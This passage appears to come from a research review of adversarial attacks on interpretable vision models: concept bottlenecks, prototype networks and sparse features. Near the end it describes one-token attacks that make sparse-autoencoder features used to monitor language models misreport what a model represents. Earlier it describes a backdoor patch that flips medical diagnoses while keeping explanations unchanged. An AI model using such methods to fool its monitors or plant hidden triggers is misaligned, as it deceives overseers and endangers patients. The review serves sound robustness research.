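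Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attack related models that recognise classes they never saw in training by predicting concepts and choosing the class with the most similar concept list. They tested three recent models with different backbones and found all three vulnerable to attacks on the concepts as well as on the class. They also found that ordinary class attacks can look more successful than they are. These models need a correction for their bias towards classes seen in training, and changing that correction after an attack restored much of the lost accuracy. A CBM whose head has been adjusted to favour rare classes could have the same problem.

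### Distances in concept space

How far must the concept scores move to change the class? For a linear head h(c) = Wc + b, there is an exact answer. Let y be the predicted class and t a rival. The lead of y over t is

m = (w_y − w_t)·c + b_y − b_t,

where w_y and w_t are the rows of W for the two classes. To remove the lead, a change δ must satisfy (w_t − w_y)·δ = m. The shortest such δ points straight along w_t − w_y:

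δ = m (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖², with length m / ‖w_t − w_y‖.

The distance to the nearest change of class is the smallest of these lengths over all rival classes. For example, suppose the lead is 1.2 and the two classes' weights differ by 0.4 on each of nine concepts. The distance is then 1.2/(0.4 × √9) = 1, which the attacker can cover by lowering each of the nine scores by about 0.33. If all nine start at 0.9, they end at about 0.57 and still count as present, as in Opsahl and Antun's attack.

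In the study with 312 concepts and 15 CUB species, Sridhar uses this distance to measure robustness and adds a training penalty to increase it. The reciprocal of the distance is the "attackability".

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Attackability | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 1.736 | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 0.004 | 236 |
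| 0.100 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,250 |

The abstract reports a distance above 4,200 and accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these figures come from different settings. The setting with a distance of 4,250 has an accuracy of 61.6%, a loss of 10.6 points. The recommended setting, 0.083, loses only 2 points, but its distance is 14.3.

A correctly classified image can have a distance of at most 17.7, the diagonal of the cube of concept scores, so its attackability is at least 0.057. Even if every misclassified image had an attackability of zero, a model with 61.6% accuracy would have an average attackability of at least 0.035, well above the 0.000 in the table.

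The method may explain these figures. Sridhar's algorithm uses a matrix pseudoinverse to compute a change that makes the target class beat all 14 others by exactly the same small amount. The attacker only needs the target to overtake the leading class, and forcing the other 14 to tie can require a much larger change that ends outside the cube. The paper also doesn't define what its "relative" distances are relative to.

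The penalty has two weaknesses. First, it rewards a longer δ regardless of its direction, so an image far on the wrong side of a boundary counts as robust, which could contribute to the loss of accuracy. Second, the pseudocode computes the penalty at the labeled concepts rather than the predicted ones, so its gradient changes only the head. The concept predictor g, which a pixel attack must pass through, therefore gets no direct training to resist attacks.

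We can therefore infer little about pixel attacks from distance in concept space. By Sridhar's Proposition 1, moving the scores by 14.3 takes a pixel change of L2 length at least 14.3/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1.3 grey levels gives a length of about 2. The bound rules out a change of that size only if L is below about 7, and Sridhar does not measure L.

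Theorem 1 makes the stronger claim that a longer concept change requires a longer pixel change, by at least the difference in length between the two concept changes divided by L. This doesn't follow from Proposition 1, which gives only a lower limit on each pixel change, because either pixel change may be far above its limit.

The function g(x) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂) is a counterexample. It has L = 1 and satisfies the theorem's full-rank condition. Raising the second concept by 0.1 requires a change of 1 in x₂, but raising the first by 0.5 requires a change of only 0.5 in x₁. The larger concept change therefore requires a smaller input change, whereas under the theorem it should require an input change at least 0.4 larger. The claim holds if g is linear with a full-rank square matrix and both changes point in the same direction. A defence that increases distances in concept space could make a model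 easier to fool by moving the nearest boundary from a concept that is hard to change to one that is easy to change.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) argues that CBMs are even more susceptible to attacks in concept space than in pixel space, because the concept space is sparser. But the survey also attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input, and by that reasoning a concept space with 112 dimensions should be safer than a pixel space with 268,203. Attacking the concept scores directly also requires access to them, for example through the interface a doctor uses to correct the model, and someone with that access could simply enter false concepts.

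### Probes on a black-box network

A black-box network has no named concepts, so we need to add them for a fair comparison. For each concept, we can train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the network's features. The probe uses the same concept labels as the CBM and takes its features from the layer matching the one that feeds the CBM's concept layer. We then run the same attack on both models, trying to flip a concept prediction without changing the predicted class.

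Probes on a network trained without concept labels are usually less accurate, and a weak probe may be easier to flip simply because it is weak. We should therefore attack only concepts that both models initially predict correctly, and compare concepts with similar margins. Keeping the class fixed also constrains attacks on the two models differently. In a CBM, erasing a concept changes the class scores, so the attacker may have to compensate with other concepts. A probe does not affect the black-box network's prediction, so the attacker may have more freedom.

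If the probes flip as easily as the CBM's concepts, the bottleneck has given people a reason to rely on the concepts without making them more fragile. In a post-hoc CBM whose concept directions come from linear classifiers, the concept scores are probe outputs on the frozen network, so the same perturbation changes both by the same amount. Any difference in how easily they flip can come only from the class constraint.

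Researchers have studied probes under attack, but not with this design. In *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on CLIP's image encoder and fitted probes for colours and shapes at every layer. They then attacked the class prediction and observed how the probe outputs changed. When an iterative attack changed the prediction from lemon to tomato, the "ovaloid" concept faded in the last layer and "sphere" appeared, but "sphere" did not change in the first layer or a middle one. Changing the prediction from lemon to banana left "yellow" unchanged throughout, as expected for two yellow fruits.

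In these examples, the attack changed the concepts that distinguish the two classes, so the probes gave a false but consistent explanation of the wrong answer. Poupart and colleagues suggest detecting attacks by looking for disagreement between early and late layers. They describe the results as preliminary and are not sure that their probes measure the named concepts. An attacker who knew about the detector could also include the early probes in the attack's objective.

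*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures the same kind of side effect on unnamed concepts that an algorithm finds in a network's layers. Of the attacks tested, C&W made the smallest perturbations and caused the fewest concept changes, but the concept weights before and after the attack still had a correlation of only 0.76.

An attacker can also corrupt the probe. TCAV, which *Concept activation vectors* (2025) attacks, takes a concept's direction from a probe, as post-hoc CBMs do. TCAV estimates how much the concept matters to a class by measuring how the class score changes along that direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) perturbs the example images that define the concept, using 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The attack moves the features of these examples towards those of unrelated images or of another concept, and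 does not change the network or its test images.

Perturbing the example images used to learn concepts substantially changed how important several concepts appeared to be for Brewer's blackbird on a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. On an ImageNet network, it made "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. Perturbations made for one network also worked on two others with different architectures, where stripes no longer appeared to matter for zebras. Post-hoc CBMs often learn their concepts from similar sets of examples, so anyone who can tamper with those images might change what a concept means for every later prediction. In such a CBM, unlike in a black-box network with a probe attached, the corrupted concept would also feed into the class prediction.

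Combining layers may reduce the effect of an attack. *GCAV* (2025) builds one concept direction from several layers and tests it with Brown and Kvinge's attack on a single layer of GoogleNet. The attack raised the TCAV score for "dotted" at that layer from 0.52 to 0.96. Averaged across layers, the score rose by 62% with TCAV and 43% with the combined direction. An attack on all the layers at once would be a fairer test of the new method.

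## Prototype layers, sparse features and other narrow layers

Other layers besides concept layers can make a network easier to read or force its information through fewer units. Prototype networks compare an image with stored image parts, sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, and a plain narrow layer has no named units. Attackers can falsify explanations based on prototypes or sparse features, much as they can falsify concepts. In one experiment on images, narrowing a plain layer made attacks far more predictable but changed robust accuracy by only about two points.

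### Prototypes taken from cars

*Birds look like cars* manipulates ProtoViT, a prototype network in which a vision transformer turns image patches into vectors. Each prototype is a stored set of up to four of these vectors. Its similarity to the best-matching patches is a sum of cosines, so it can't exceed 4. A linear head computes the class from all the similarities. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real training image, so people can view the prototype as a picture.

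In the projection step, the attack replaces each prototype of a trained bird classifier with the most similar vector from a patch of a car photograph. Fine-tuning then recovers most of the lost accuracy.

| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes, without the search | Car prototypes, with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
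| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

The losses range from 1.5 to 6.7 points. One manipulated model recognises a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. A large enough set of prototypes probably keeps most of the information in the features, whatever the prototypes depict, as with the random concept directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

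A second attack plants a backdoor in PIP-Net, a prototype network without a projection step. The attacker fine-tunes the model on medical images that have a small patch in one corner and are labeled with the opposite diagnosis. An extra loss term keeps the model's internal representation of these images close to the original, so the displayed explanation hardly changes. On skin lesions and bone X-rays, the patch changed 75% to 91% of predictions, depending on the dataset and backbone. When the attacker dropped the extra term for images with the patch, the model displayed misleading evidence for the new diagnosis, and the patch changed 78% to 97% of predictions. With a ConvNeXt backbone on skin lesions, neither version of the attack lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

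*Birds look like cars* argues, but does not test, that CBMs are safer because their labeled concepts leave no projection step to exploit and because people could compare the concepts with the image. A backdoor in a CBM would have to change the concept scores, since the class depends only on them, but it might not have to change which concepts count as present. Opsahl and Antun's attack, which uses no backdoor, already changes the class while the same concepts still count as present.

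These experiments include no black-box network and no attack with a pixel budget, so they are evidence about explanations, not robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested one prototype network, PixPNet, which changed its predictions slightly more often than a ResNet did, but under random changes rather than attacks.

Concept transformers use attention to match parts of an image to concepts. Researchers can try to stabilise them by adding perturbations during training. If they compare the result with the same transformer trained without them, they measure the effect of the perturbations, because both models have the concept layer. To measure the effect of the layer, they would also need an ordinary vision transformer trained with the same perturbations.

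### Features that share directions

A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if it stores each one as a direction and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose that a layer's activations are z = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. Reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·z = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ).

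The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. Suppose fifty features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The reading then moves by 0.6, compared with 0.1 if all the directions were at right angles. If the attacker's total change across all features is instead limited to an L2 norm of 0.1, the overlap raises the shift only from 0.1 to about 0.12, so how much superposition helps the attacker depends heavily on the norm.

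*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They kept the width and the loss fixed and varied only the share of features active at once, because networks store more features when each is rarely active.

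Vulnerability, measured as the increase in reconstruction error under a one-step L2 attack, generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the number. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the undefended networks had about twice as much interference between features. (Anyone reimplementing the measure should divide the squared size of the weight matrix by the number of hidden units. The printed formula uses the symbol for the number of features, and the result would then rarely exceed 1.)

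These networks have no classes, so the result can't be compared directly with a classifier's robust accuracy. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a small classifier instead. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The true class can be recomputed after an attack, so a changed prediction counts as an adversarial example only if the true class stays the same. The network has two linear layers with m units between them and is trained only on class labels. The table gives its robust accuracy at an attack budget of 0.2.

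| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes increases along each row, which also makes the task harder because there are more wrong classes to confuse with the right one. Comparing rows helps rule this out as the only cause. Robust accuracy is 87.2% with ten classes and five units, but 11.1% with eight classes and two units. In this task, a narrow layer clearly makes a network easier to fool.

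Stevinson and colleagues also derive the best L2 perturbation for turning class s into class t:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s),

where W_e is the first layer's weight matrix and w_t and w_s are the weight vectors of the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found were closely aligned with this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But the formula is simply the gradient of the gap between two class scores, and it holds for any network with two linear layers, whether or not features overlap. Since PGD follows gradients, it should find nearly this direction in either case. The robust accuracies are therefore better evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

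### Varying the width of a vision transformer

The image experiments of Stevinson and colleagues are the most relevant to CBMs. The researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores and varied its width. Every network trained on the same class loss without concept labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of width. Comparing a full-width network with a matched black-box network would do much the same, but the widest layer they tested has one unit per class, which is still narrower than the transformer's 384 features.

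To measure how predictable the attacks were, they computed two numbers for each class c. The first, w_c·(w_t − w_s), uses only the last layer's weights to predict how an attack from class s to class t should affect class c. The second uses the gradient of class c's score to estimate how much the actual pixel perturbation changes that score. They then correlated the two numbers across classes, leaving out s and t, whose changes follow from the attacker's goal.

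The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per width and L∞ PGD at a budget of 2/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Units in the narrow layer | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
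| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

As the layer narrows from ten units to two, the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.89, but robust accuracy falls by only 2.3 points. That drop is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but clean accuracy falls far more, by 31.5 points. As a result, the two-unit network keeps the largest share of its correct answers under attack.

The high correlation at two units is partly geometric. The network computes all ten class scores from two numbers, so an attack that lowers one score and raises another leaves little room for the other eight to vary independently. With ten units, they have more room. A high correlation therefore means we can predict an attack's side effects from the last layer's weights, but the attack may still need just as large a perturbation to succeed.

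Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from the nearly constant robust accuracy that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, roughly in line with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy barely changed. But if superposition in the narrow layer were the main cause of vulnerability, widening the layer should have raised robust accuracy substantially, as it did in the small classifier. Weaknesses in earlier layers may matter more in the image networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and note that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

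The budget of 2/255 may also be too large to show an effect. Even the widest network is close to the 10% accuracy of random guessing, which leaves little room for the others to do worse. Smaller budgets would be more informative. It would also help to measure robust accuracy on the paper's ResNet-50 networks, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.2% at ten units to 94.5% at two. For those networks, the paper reports the correlation, which rose from 0.33 to 0.80, but not robust accuracy.

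The same gap affects Stevinson and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. They trained transformers without a narrow layer and varied the weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. With stronger weight decay, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Their suggestion could be true, but the correlation can't establish it, as their own experiment with narrow layers shows.

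Barsbey and colleagues found lower robust accuracy in networks with low-rank weights, but they compressed layers throughout the network. Narrowing only the last step may do less harm. This suggests that a CBM's robustness may depend less on how many concepts it has than on how it learns them. The evidence doesn't cover very short concept lists, though, because the narrowest layers tested had one unit for every five classes. The CBM of Zhang and colleagues has 15 concepts for 200 bird species, or one for every 13.

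Two layers of the same width can have different vulnerabilities. Suppose a layer has two units, and classes 1 and 2 have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 along the difference between their vectors leaves class 3's score unchanged if class 3 has the vector (1, 1)/√2, but lowers it sharply if class 3 has (1, −1)/√2.

This arrangement affects whether attacks transfer between models. In the small classifier with seven classes and two units, Stevinson and colleagues made the evidence for certain classes tend to appear together. When the data forced independently trained networks into almost the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated evidence, the arrangements differed and 5% transferred. Concept labels may have a similar effect, because they give every CBM the same information about which classes share attributes. Two CBMs trained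 on the same concepts might then share more weak points than two black-box networks do, which would matter when combining several CBMs to gain robustness.

### Features with a single meaning

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, giving each unit a single meaning might make it more robust. A concept layer partly does this by giving each concept its own unit. But the classes that the head predicts from those units still overlap when they share concepts, and features can overlap in all the layers that compute the concepts, which an attack on the pixels passes through first.

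Gorton and Lewis looked for a link between robustness and superposition in real networks, using ResNet-18 models adversarially trained on ImageNet at L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstruct the activations from them. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

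There is at least one other explanation, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. If a robust network's activations varied in only eight directions, an SAE could reconstruct them with eight active features, however many concepts shared those directions. Measuring how many directions the activations use would help to rule this out. Gorton and Lewis also changed the training objective and observed the effect on superposition, so their experiment can't show whether reducing superposition would make an image network more robust. They say they had no way to test that outside toy models.

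A small experiment in the appendix to Stevinson and colleagues' paper comes closer to testing a layer of sparse features as a defence. They inserted a trained SAE at one layer of CLIP's image encoder and passed its reconstruction to the rest of the network. The SAE expands 768 values into 49,152 features. They tested it on images that the encoder classified correctly before an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.02 and incorrectly after it.

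With the SAE at layers 2, 5 or 8, the encoder classified only 1% to 2% of the attacked images correctly. At layer 11, the last one, it got 11% right but also lost 14% of the clean images. Some of the recovered images may have been close to a class boundary, where any disturbance could change the prediction. The attack was computed without the SAE in place. An attacker who followed the gradient through the SAE would probably do better, so the 11% is an upper estimate.

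### One-token attacks on language model features

People also use SAEs to monitor language models, reading the active features as a summary of what the model represents. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether small changes to a prompt can make that summary inaccurate. The attack replaces one token (a word or part of a word) or adds one at the end. It uses gradients to pick promising tokens, tries them, and keeps the one that changes the SAE's features most in the desired direction.

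They attacked SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, on short texts such as news headlines and harmful requests. One version of the attack tries to make the active features match those of an unrelated text. On Gemma 2 9B, a single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's features. Another version, which tries only to change the original features, left roughly 20% to 30% of them in place. Attacks on individual features could change over 60% of them in most settings, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. These attacks failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation, probably because many of those never activate on any input.

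These figures are averages over every position in the prompt. A real attacker would choose the most effective position, so the worst case is more severe. But one token can be a tenth of a short prompt, and changing it may change the meaning, in which case some features should change too. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced single words with synonyms. About 66% to 73% of the active features remained, and none of the individually selected features switched on or off. The set of active features is unstable even under harmless edits, but an attack changes it much more.

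To check whether the attack had changed the language model's own representation, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. The attack raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the SAE is fragile while the underlying model stays stable.

The comparison is uneven because the attack targeted the SAE's features, not the probes. A one-token change may also leave a broad property such as harmfulness intact while altering many finer features. A fairer test would attack the probes under the same one-token limit, or train probes for the same specific concepts as the SAE features.

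The language model doesn't use the SAE's features to produce its output, so these attacks affect only the explanation. In a concept-bottleneck language model, the output depends on the named concepts, so changing them can change the answer. To compare such a model with an ordinary one, we could add the same narrow layer to two copies of a language model, train one with concept labels and the other without, and attack both with the same number of token changes. For a text classifier with 15-token inputs and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 450,000 ways to replace one token in each input. With a small model, we could check them all for a sample of inputs. This would give both models' exact robust accuracy to one-token replacements on that sample, and gradient masking could not inflate the result.
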